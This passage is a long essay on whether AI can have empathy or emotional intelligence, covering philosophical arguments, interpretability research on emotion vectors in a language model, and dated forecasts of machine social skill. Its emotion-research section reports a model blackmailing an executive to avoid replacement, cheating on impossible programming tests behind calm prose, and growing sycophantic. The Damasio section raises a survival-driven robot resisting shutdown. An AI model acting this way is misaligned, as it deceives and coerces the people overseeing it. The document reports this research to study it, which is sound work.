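Montemayor and colleagues think medical care requires a doctor who feels empathy. A patient may say in an anxious voice that her headache kept coming back, and hold back the rest until she senses that the doctor has noticed her worry. Patients also tend to trust doctors who seem worried when they hear something worrying, and they are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis coped better afterwards.

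But all these benefits depend on what the patient perceives. Montemayor and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that the doctor needn't have any particular conscious feeling. They argue that the doctor's attention and motive matter instead, and would rule out even a conscious machine that lacked them. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a machine can help only by accident. A smoke alarm has no motives, but it goes off in a fire because its makers designed it to. Developers likewise train chatbots to respond to distress. They also want users to come back, but some private clinics have similarly mixed motives.

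Requiring a machine to feel empathy may also hold it to a stricter standard than health care staff have to meet. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a machine could plausibly do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), however, names therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness as work in which patients need to feel that somebody truly cares.

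*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) sorts patients by how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. Somebody who wants exercises for panic attacks might do well with a chatbot, while many callers to crisis lines mainly want someone to talk to. But patients can misjudge their needs, and some may learn practical skills best from a therapist who cares about them. In one internet-based treatment with a human guide, patients' bond with the program predicted how far their symptoms fell, and their bond with the therapist predicted whether they stuck with the treatment. Therabot's users formed a strong bond with software alone, so people may be able to feel cared for by something that has no feelings.

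### What does feeling add to knowing?

Affective empathy might also matter because it moves people to act. Yoshida and Man (2025) explored this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using simulated agents in a setup based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step can either eat or pass food to its partner, which has no other way to get it. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

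The possessor's "drive", *D*, measures how far it is from its preferred state, and is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. It learns by trial and error to bring *D* down. To simulate affective empathy, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

They compared four versions:

| Version | Possessor can see partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned to do |
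|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely pass food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely pass food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Pass food often, to be safe |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Pass food when the partner needs it |

Both agents kept going for long only when the partner's drive counted. Two more complicated simulations, in which agents moved around, gave the same result.

Cognitive empathy was bound to fail because an agent that learns only from its own energy always does best by eating, as Yoshida and Man show before running the simulation. The simulation still illustrates that an agent can know about a need without acting on it, as a confidence trickster can. It doesn't show that helping requires feeling, because the helpful agents differed from the selfish ones by one term in a formula, which is hardly enough to give them feelings. A developer could in principle train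 a chatbot on its users' later well-being in the same way but, like Owen, would have to rely on evidence that arrives late and is hard to measure.

### Does empathy matter because it costs something?

Anat Perry argued in 2023 that AI would never convey the essence of human empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* quotes her central premise, that AI "entails no emotional or time cost". In the 2024 article on therapy, she and her colleagues explained that people have limited time and emotional energy and save much of their empathy for those close to them, so receiving it is a sign that the recipient matters to them. A chatbot has no such limits and would respond just as warmly to anyone.

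For example, suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her new flatmate cares about her. Flatmates who care would give up an evening for her 80 percent of the time, and flatmates who don't would do so 10 percent of the time. If he gives up his evening, the probability that he cares rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. If comforting her required no sacrifice, both kinds of flatmate would do it every time, and the probability would stay at 50 percent.

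The best-known reply is *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. They set aside whether AI can be empathic and consider only whether its expressions of empathy help. They argue that the effort empathy takes has drawbacks, because people avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of it, favour their own group and bend rules for those they feel sorry for. When they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments, it showed none of these tendencies. This was an informal check on an early model, though the lack of fatigue is easy to believe.

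Inzlicht and colleagues concede that people may feel most cared for when someone chooses to make an effort for them, but they call this an open question. They also worry that unconditional sympathy may encourage bad behavior, and the experiments on flattery and quarrels have since given that worry some support.

The two sides mostly address different questions, with Perry focusing on what kindness reveals about the giver and Inzlicht and colleagues on what it does for the receiver. A patient learns more about a nurse from sympathy shown at the end of a double shift than at the start, but the nurse is also more likely to run out of sympathy by then.

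*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* tries to separate the value of empathy from the effort it takes. It cites a study in which people who learned that empathy was unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug somebody from another group. The people they hugged would probably not have valued the hug less if they had known about this belief, but the hug took the same time and nerve whatever the hugger believed. The article also imagines an algorithm tuned to one person, who would matter more to it than anyone else. That person might well enjoy this, but the algorithm would not have chosen them, and its maker would presumably sell the same devotion to everybody.

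Inzlicht has also defended empathic AI by comparing today's alarm with early fears that the telephone would destroy intimacy. The comparison is weak because a telephone call always had a person at the other end. Perry's argument seems right about signals, but it supports only the modest conclusion that a machine's kindness isn't evidence of commitment. People may still find that kindness comforting.

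### Does emotion need a body that can die?

The OECD's scale requires a body at its highest level by definition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio offers a reason why a body might matter. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from *homeostasis*, the process by which a living thing keeps its temperature, chemistry and so on within the limits it can survive:

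1. Living things have to regulate their bodies to stay alive.
2. Feelings are the mental expression of how that is going, and they guide behaviour.
3. Today's machines have no such stake in anything, because people keep them powered and repaired.
4. Today's machines therefore have no feelings, and don't care what they do.

Machines might still match human social understanding one day, and Man and Damasio want to build ones that do have a stake in their own survival. They would use soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its "skin" and start to repair it, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They also propose linking a robot's feelings to other people's, which is roughly what Yoshida and Man later simulated. *Need is All You Need* (2022) applied the idea of a stake to a neural network that sorts objects into categories,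 by making the network vulnerable to the objects it was sorting.

Damasio also co-wrote a more ambitious proposal, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which suggests how a machine that can break or die might come to care about others. To last a long time, the machine has to keep its options open. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so it benefits from keeping reliable partners in good condition, and may eventually treat them almost as part of itself.

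Man and Damasio outline a way to study this but don't test it. Their idea explains some kinds of care less well than others, such as looking after dying relatives who will never be able to do anything in return. A machine with a drive to survive might also resist being switched off. They recognise this danger and rely on the robot's empathy to prevent it, but that is a big assumption because nobody has built such a robot.

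Self-regulation may not produce feelings. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is regulating its own state, but few people think it feels hunger. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes internal readings that directly steer a machine from readings it merely reports. The vacuum cleaner's battery level is the first kind. The paper does not claim that machines built on its framework would have experiences.

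However, a machine may not need feelings of its own to understand people socially, because people have written so much about theirs. Somebody blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. Similarly, a language model can learn from text that humiliation often makes people want to be alone. Models' high scores on written tests suggest they have learned a great deal this way.

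The record has gaps, though, because people seldom write down details such as how long they waited before knocking on a door. This may partly explain why timing is so hard for models. A body can also provide a shortcut to understanding others. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man's possessor could see only its partner's outward "expressions". It learned how its own expressions arose from its energy and assumed that its partner's worked the same way. A chatbot has no bodily states to compare with Ruth's, so it has to learn from what others have written.

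### Emotions inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied what the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned from that record. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion or any direct synonym. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal state, which at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. For each emotion, they averaged these lists and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting pattern, called an "emotion vector", tends to be strong when a text involves that emotion.

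The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, the same two dimensions psychologists have long used to map human emotions. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlation with those ratings was 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers were not surprised, since human writing contains the same structure. The result is still good evidence that a system without a body can learn how emotions relate to one another.

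The patterns respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, even though only the number changed.

To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers added vectors to the model's internal state while it was working, a method called steering. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 percent, and steering the other way cut it to zero, according to a summary by Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*

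Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher, so developers may find it hard to remove flattery without also removing warmth. A model's tone can also mislead. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while writing calm, methodical prose.

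Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns and their effects "functional emotions", and they stress that the findings don't show that the model feels anything. Besides the lack of a body, they point to several differences from human emotion. The model uses the same vectors for the user, for characters in stories and for the assistant it is playing. The vectors also track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas Ruth would stay sad while reading a cheerful email. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one. They add that a model can look back at earlier text, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.

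Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong for Claude. They argue that emotions help people interpret situations and also reorganise how they think. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster, and the change lasts for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in Claude. They also object that a consistent pattern for each emotion looks more like knowledge of a concept than the emotion itself, because brain activity varies greatly from one instance of fear to another.

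The second objection relies on Barrett's view of emotions, which other psychologists contest. The point about reorganisation is stronger, but researchers could test it. For example, reasoning models vary in how long they work before answering, so researchers could measure whether steering a model towards "desperate" makes it decide sooner. In the programming tests, the "desperate" pattern rose after each failure and subsided once the model's solution passed. This faintly suggests an emotional episode, but the pattern may only have reflected that the text was about failure.

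Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or even conscious feeling for emotion. They note that a crowd under threat can show something like fear, with its attention and decisions changing together, though it has no single body. If a language model showed lasting changes of this kind, they would be willing to say it had emotions.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes looking instead for emotional patterns that follow a system's own history and circumstances, and that human writing about emotions can't fully explain. These would be better evidence than steering, which can't settle the matter because strengthening any concept that a model uses to predict text will change the text. Even these patterns would be evidence about how the system works, and people would still disagree about whether it felt anything.

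### Should some jobs stay with people anyway?

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was shocked at how readily people confided in it and at psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy. His argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) can be put like this:

1. Some roles, such as judge and therapist, call for wisdom and understanding that come from living as a human being.
2. A computer doesn't live as a human being, so even its correct decisions in these roles would rest on grounds that nobody should accept.
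3. People therefore ought not to give computers these roles.

This is a claim about what people should do, and no forecast follows from it. Weizenbaum was willing to suppose a computer might sometimes reach the right decision. Whether he was right doesn't depend on whether chatbots become better than the best therapists, or on whether people refuse to use them. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces is similar, because it applies however accurate the software is.

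Recent versions of the argument are narrower. *Why care resists coding* accepts AI that supports doctors and nurses who remain answerable for what they tell patients. It objects mainly to AI that replaces them in dealing with patients. The "immoral" half of Montemayor and colleagues' argument concerns deception, for example of people with dementia who believe a machine cares about them. Montemayor and colleagues would allow a sort of smart journal that gives people feedback on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy. They fear that hospitals short of money would use the word as an excuse to pay for fewer hours of human care, and that patients would come to expect less.

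Refusing to use machines has drawbacks too. Someone kept awake by worry at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to. Without it, they would have nobody until society provided more people to help, as Weizenbaum's supporters could argue it should.

### Which standard does each argument affect?

The table shows how much each argument would matter under the three standards if its premises were true.

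| Argument | Test standard | Conduct standard | Experience standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy requires feeling | None, since tests measure knowledge | Matters where people need somebody to feel for them | Decisive for machines that don't feel |
| Empathy has to cost the giver something | None | Limits what a machine's kindness can show about its commitment | Little, since a being could have feelings and never tire |
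| Emotion needs a vulnerable body | Little, since models can learn from written records | May make timing and motivation harder to learn | Decisive for today's machines, but not for ones with such a body |
| Some jobs should stay with people | None | None, though it may limit where machines get to try | None |

A sceptic who argues that machines will never meet the conduct standard must also claim that something without feelings will eventually treat people worse. That may be true. Owen remembers Ruth's performance review the next day partly because seeing her unhappy bothered him. A chatbot with a record of the conversation could also ask her about it. Only a study that followed people like Ruth for months could show whether being asked by a chatbot helped them less.

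## When do forecasters expect a match, and how good is their record?

Forecasters have been predicting when clever devices and socially skilled machines will arrive since at least 1991. Some of the dates have passed, so a few of the forecasts can now be checked. Others are hard to score even in hindsight, because the forecasters never explained what would count as coming true.

### Devices that know how you feel

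Gartner (2018), a research and advisory firm, predicted in January of that year that by 2022 personal devices would know more about a person's emotional state than the person's family did. Voice assistants were spreading quickly, and prototypes already analysed people's faces, voices and habits. Gartner expected phones, wearables and cars to collect the same kind of data and respond to their owners' moods.

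The forecast failed on any ordinary reading. In 2022 the typical smart speaker still matched requests to a fixed list of commands. In 2026 the best multimodal models were still worse than people at judging from a video whether someone wanted a response.

In one sense, Gartner's prediction came true, because a watch that records Ruth's pulse all night holds more measurements of her body than Owen ever will. But that was already so in 2018, and a fast pulse doesn't reveal that she is humiliated. Gartner also had a reason to make a bold prediction. In the same press release, it warned device makers that they would "face marginalization" unless they built AI into every aspect of their products, and it pointed clients to a fuller report.

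Two articles published by the World Economic Forum in 2017 expected a match to take longer. *Will AI ever be able to understand emotion*, from January, expected AI to match people at recognising most emotions "in the next few decades", but doubted that it would ever feel them. It also questioned whether AI could ever understand sarcasm, since the same sentence can be sarcastic in one setting and sincere in another. But by 2024, GPT-4 did as well as people or better on written stories that involved irony.

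The other article that November, *Relax*, by Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby, describes an imaginary day in 2030, when every phone, car and household device has an "emotion chip" that senses moods from voice and gesture. Her daughter Jana lands in London after a night flight. Jana's digital assistant, which she has used since she was a teenager, detects that she is exhausted and offers to move some of her meetings. At work, a dashboard tracks her staff's feelings and flags that the team in Jordan is unusually anxious.

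Detecting tiredness is the easy part, and new cars in the EU already have to do it. The scenario's dashboard could fail in much of Europe even if the software worked perfectly, because the EU bans inferring emotions at work. Jana's company has staff in 58 countries, and the ban would cover any who work in the EU.

### Devices by the billion

Forecasts of device shipments should be easier to check than forecasts of machines' emotional intelligence. Deloitte's *Pervasive intelligence* (2018) cited a projection that annual shipments of devices with embedded AI would rise from 79 million in 2017 to 1.2 billion in 2023. That is a fifteenfold increase in six years, or about 57 percent a year.

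Whether that forecast came true depends on what counts as embedded AI. Deloitte also predicted that more than half a billion mobile chips running machine learning would be in use or on sale in 2018. At 57 percent growth, the first forecast implied only about 124 million devices that year, so the two figures evidently measured different things. If any phone that listens for a wake word or recognises its owner's face counts, the first forecast was probably about right, since manufacturers sell more than a billion phones a year. ABI Research, which counts AI chips in phones and PCs, forecast 1.3 billion for 2025. On that narrower count, the first forecast was probably a year or two early.

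GESDA, a Geneva foundation that asks scientists about future breakthroughs, looks much further ahead in *Intelligent devices*. It expects simple AI models to be everywhere within five years and autonomous robots to spread widely within ten. After 25 years, it expects ambient intelligence, meaning that everything people have built responds to them intuitively and almost undetectably. GESDA gives no starting year, but the 25-year point is probably around 2050.

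Philips was working towards much the same thing in 1998, with 2020 as its target. Ambient intelligence was then expected in 22 years and is now expected in 25, partly because the goal has grown from a home full of helpful electronics to the whole built environment. Weiser forecast rooms filled with hundreds of networked computers, but people took to carrying one powerful computer in their pockets instead.

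### McKinsey's dates for social and emotional skill

The consulting firm McKinsey has published the most detailed dates. In 2017 and 2023, it drew on experts' estimates of when technology would match people at each of a list of work abilities. It divided social and emotional skill into sensing, reasoning and output. In Ruth's performance review, for example, sensing would mean noticing that she has gone quiet, reasoning would mean working out why and what would help, and output would mean responding in suitable words and tone.

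McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* gives approximate years for reaching the level of the median person. The table compares the social abilities with three others.

| Ability | Estimate made in 2017 | Estimate made in 2023 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
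| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |

McKinsey expected technology to compete with the top quarter of people on every ability before 2040, but did not give a separate year for each ability. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, writing in Deseret News in 2023, took the estimates to mean that AI would outdo three-quarters of workers at social and emotional skills by the mid-2030s.

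These years are less exact than they look, because McKinsey's experts gave ranges. For understanding ordinary language, the chart's description moves the date from about 2055 to about 2025, but McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* says the earliest year for median performance moved from 2027 to 2023. The revision is therefore about thirty years or four, depending on which part of the range you compare.

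The change was still large. In 2017, experts expected machines to match human social reasoning in 33 years. Six years later the estimate was ten years, compared with the 27 that would have remained under the earlier forecast. McKinsey attributes the revision to generative AI, especially its ability with language, which suggests that the experts of 2017 had not expected social skill to be a by-product of learning from text.

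The forecasts may also have the order wrong. McKinsey put sensing first and reasoning last, which makes sense if a machine has to notice a feeling before it can reason about it. But a written question already describes what the machine would otherwise have to notice. Models outscored the median adult on most published written tests by early 2025, eight years before McKinsey's date for reasoning. In 2026 they were still well behind people at predicting from video what a passer-by would do.

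A written test is very different from a job, though, and McKinsey's estimates are about tasks at work. A machine could handle complaints as well as the median call-centre employee and still be no help to Ruth on the evening of her review.

McKinsey's researchers were still cautious two years later. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours, but that social and emotional skills mostly remained beyond it. In their chart, about 32 percent of all hours require social and emotional abilities. Technology could automate 28 percent of those hours (9 of the 32 points), compared with 71 percent of the rest (48 of 68).

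### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, defined their disagreement much more carefully. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), they intended it to be the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking.

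Kapor's reasons were close to those of people who think emotion needs a body. He argued that humans have bodies and feelings, and that a machine with neither would struggle to keep passing as human.

The rules make that pretence hard to keep up. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor*, a prediction market page, quotes a further rule that each session must contain at least three such trials.

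The bet is still open. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor didn't have to pay, partly because those conversations lasted only five minutes. The more convincing results that Jones and Bergen published in 2026 don't settle the bet either, because their longest games lasted fifteen minutes.

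Forecasters favour Kurzweil. Manifold's traders gave him a 60 percent chance in July 2025. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85 percent in October 2025, with 525 forecasters.

A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Kurzweil wins, Manifold's 60 percent will score (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 and Metaculus's 85 percent will score 0.02. If he loses, they will score 0.36 and 0.72. The more confident forecast therefore risks a much worse score for the chance of a slightly better one.

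Kurzweil could also lose on a technicality. In comments on *AGI When*, a related Manifold market, one user argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. The comments also included the possibility that judges would spot the machine because it was obviously cleverer than a person. Either man could concede before anyone runs the test.

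These are anonymous remarks on a betting site, and the first seems too strong. Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as real people in Jones and Bergen's games when instructed to play a character, without special training in deceit. But the remarks do identify a weakness in the bet. A machine might have all the social understanding Kapor thought impossible and still fail because its makers had trained it to say it was a machine.

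### What researchers and forecasting sites expect

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about machine ability in general. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. The later survey gave an even chance of full automation of every *occupation* by 2116.

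The two answers are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Perhaps "occupation" made the researchers think of nurses and teachers, while "task" made them think of something they could program. A gap this large is a reason not to rely much on any single year from such a survey.

The survey also covered a few dozen specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The most social was probably providing telephone banking services. None of the tasks was to work out how somebody felt or to comfort them, so the survey has no date for when machines will match human social or emotional intelligence.

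Questions on forecasting sites come a little closer to social intelligence. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) had a central estimate of 10 May 2029 in October 2025, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The 96 people who had answered a related question expected an AI to pass a "laugh test" in January 2026, give or take a couple of years. Being funny and passing for human are both social skills, but a machine could do both without being much help to someone in trouble.

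### The forecasts and their outcomes

The table lists the dated forecasts in the order in which people made them, with their state in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | What was to happen | By | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiser | 1991 | Rooms full of networked computers become the main way of using computers | About 2011 | Wrong; phones took that place |
| Philips | 1998 | Hidden devices at home sense people and anticipate their wishes | 2020 | Not achieved |
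| Kapor and Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes a Turing test with two-hour interviews (Kurzweil says yes) | 2029 | Open; machines have passed much shorter tests |
| World Economic Forum | January 2017 | AI matches people at recognising most emotions | "Next few decades" | Not due; largely true in writing but not in live situations |
| El Kaliouby | November 2017 | Every device has a chip that senses moods | 2030 | Not due; looks unlikely |
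| McKinsey | 2017 | Technology matches the median person at social sensing, output and reasoning at work | 2037, 2048, 2050 | Not due; far too late for written reasoning |
| Gartner | January 2018 | Personal devices know more about a person's emotional state than the family does | 2022 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Deloitte (citing a projection) | November 2018 | Yearly shipments of devices with embedded AI reach 1.2 billion | 2023 | About right or slightly early, depending on the count |
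| McKinsey | 2023 | The same three social abilities as in 2017 | 2030, 2031, 2033 | Not due; too late for written reasoning |
| McKinsey | 2023 | Technology competes with the top quarter of people on every ability | Before 2040 | Not due |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Not due |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | An AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | May 2029 | Not due |
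| GESDA | Undated | Surroundings everywhere respond intelligently to people | About 2050 | Not due |

Only four of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. Weiser, Philips and Gartner were too optimistic, and Deloitte's projection was roughly right if we are generous about what counts. This sample is biased toward optimists, because they set shorter deadlines and only forecasts with fairly short deadlines can be checked by now.

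Forecasts that were too pessimistic are easier to overlook because their dates are still in the future. McKinsey's 2017 estimate for social reasoning was 2050, which already looks about 25 years too late for reasoning about written situations. In this small record, forecasters were too optimistic about devices that sense people and too pessimistic about programs that read about them.

### Wrong year or wrong question?

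Weiser was wrong at least partly about timing. He described an arrangement that anyone could recognise, and it could still come about. Gartner got the timing wrong too, but it also defined its forecast poorly. Another ten years wouldn't settle it, because two people could look at the same watch in 2032 and still disagree about whether it "knows" more than Ruth's family does.

Whether the same machines seem ahead of schedule or behind it also depends on how a match is defined. A prediction of a match in 2030 was too cautious if the standard is the written tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to language models, but it looks optimistic if the standard is the robot-tray study from a year later.

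A forecaster who said that machines would "match human emotional intelligence by 2030" could therefore claim to be right already, and a critic could deny it for decades. A better question would name a date and a test, such as whether a randomised trial will find by the end of 2030 that chatbots help people make up after a quarrel as often as friends do. Both sides would then know who was right, although the question covers only a small part of the conduct standard.

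No such wording is available for the experience standard, because there is no agreed test to name.

### Reasons for faster or slower progress

Forecasters who expect faster progress mostly point to better models and more computing power. Orrell thought these would probably bring McKinsey's dates forward again. Yee and colleagues note that models can now handle sound, images and video as well as text, and that agents can carry out work in several steps. GESDA expects better simulations to make training robots quicker and cheaper, and more efficient chips to let small machines run larger models.

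More computing power helps most where there is plenty of data to learn from, and the remaining skills have less of it. The World Economic Forum article warned in 2017 that AI might lack good enough data on subjective matters such as emotion. Text turned out to supply a great deal of that data, but not much about timing, and a small model's timing did not improve even when Hu and colleagues trained it on examples from video. McKinsey's dates jumped between 2017 and 2023 largely because of progress in language, so a similar jump may not happen for skills that depend on watching people.

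Yee and colleagues also argue that much work with people needs awareness in real time, as when a teacher reads a pupil's expression or a salesperson senses that a client is losing interest. They add that customers, students and patients often prefer a human being. That preference could keep people in these jobs after machines have learned to do them, so the number of human teachers will be a poor measure of what machines can do.

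If a match requires a capable body, there are further reasons to expect a wait. Most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours on a charge. According to Yee and colleagues, advanced models that are safe around people cost $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and the price would have to fall to roughly $20,000 to $50,000 before employers bought them in large numbers.

Even capable machines take time to spread, as electricity did, which took more than 30 years. In 2023, McKinsey's midpoint estimate for when half of the work people then did would be automated was 2045, more than a decade after the date by which its experts expected technology to match the median person at social reasoning. A forecast of when machines can do something and a forecast of when most people will see them do it may therefore differ by ten or twenty years and both be right.
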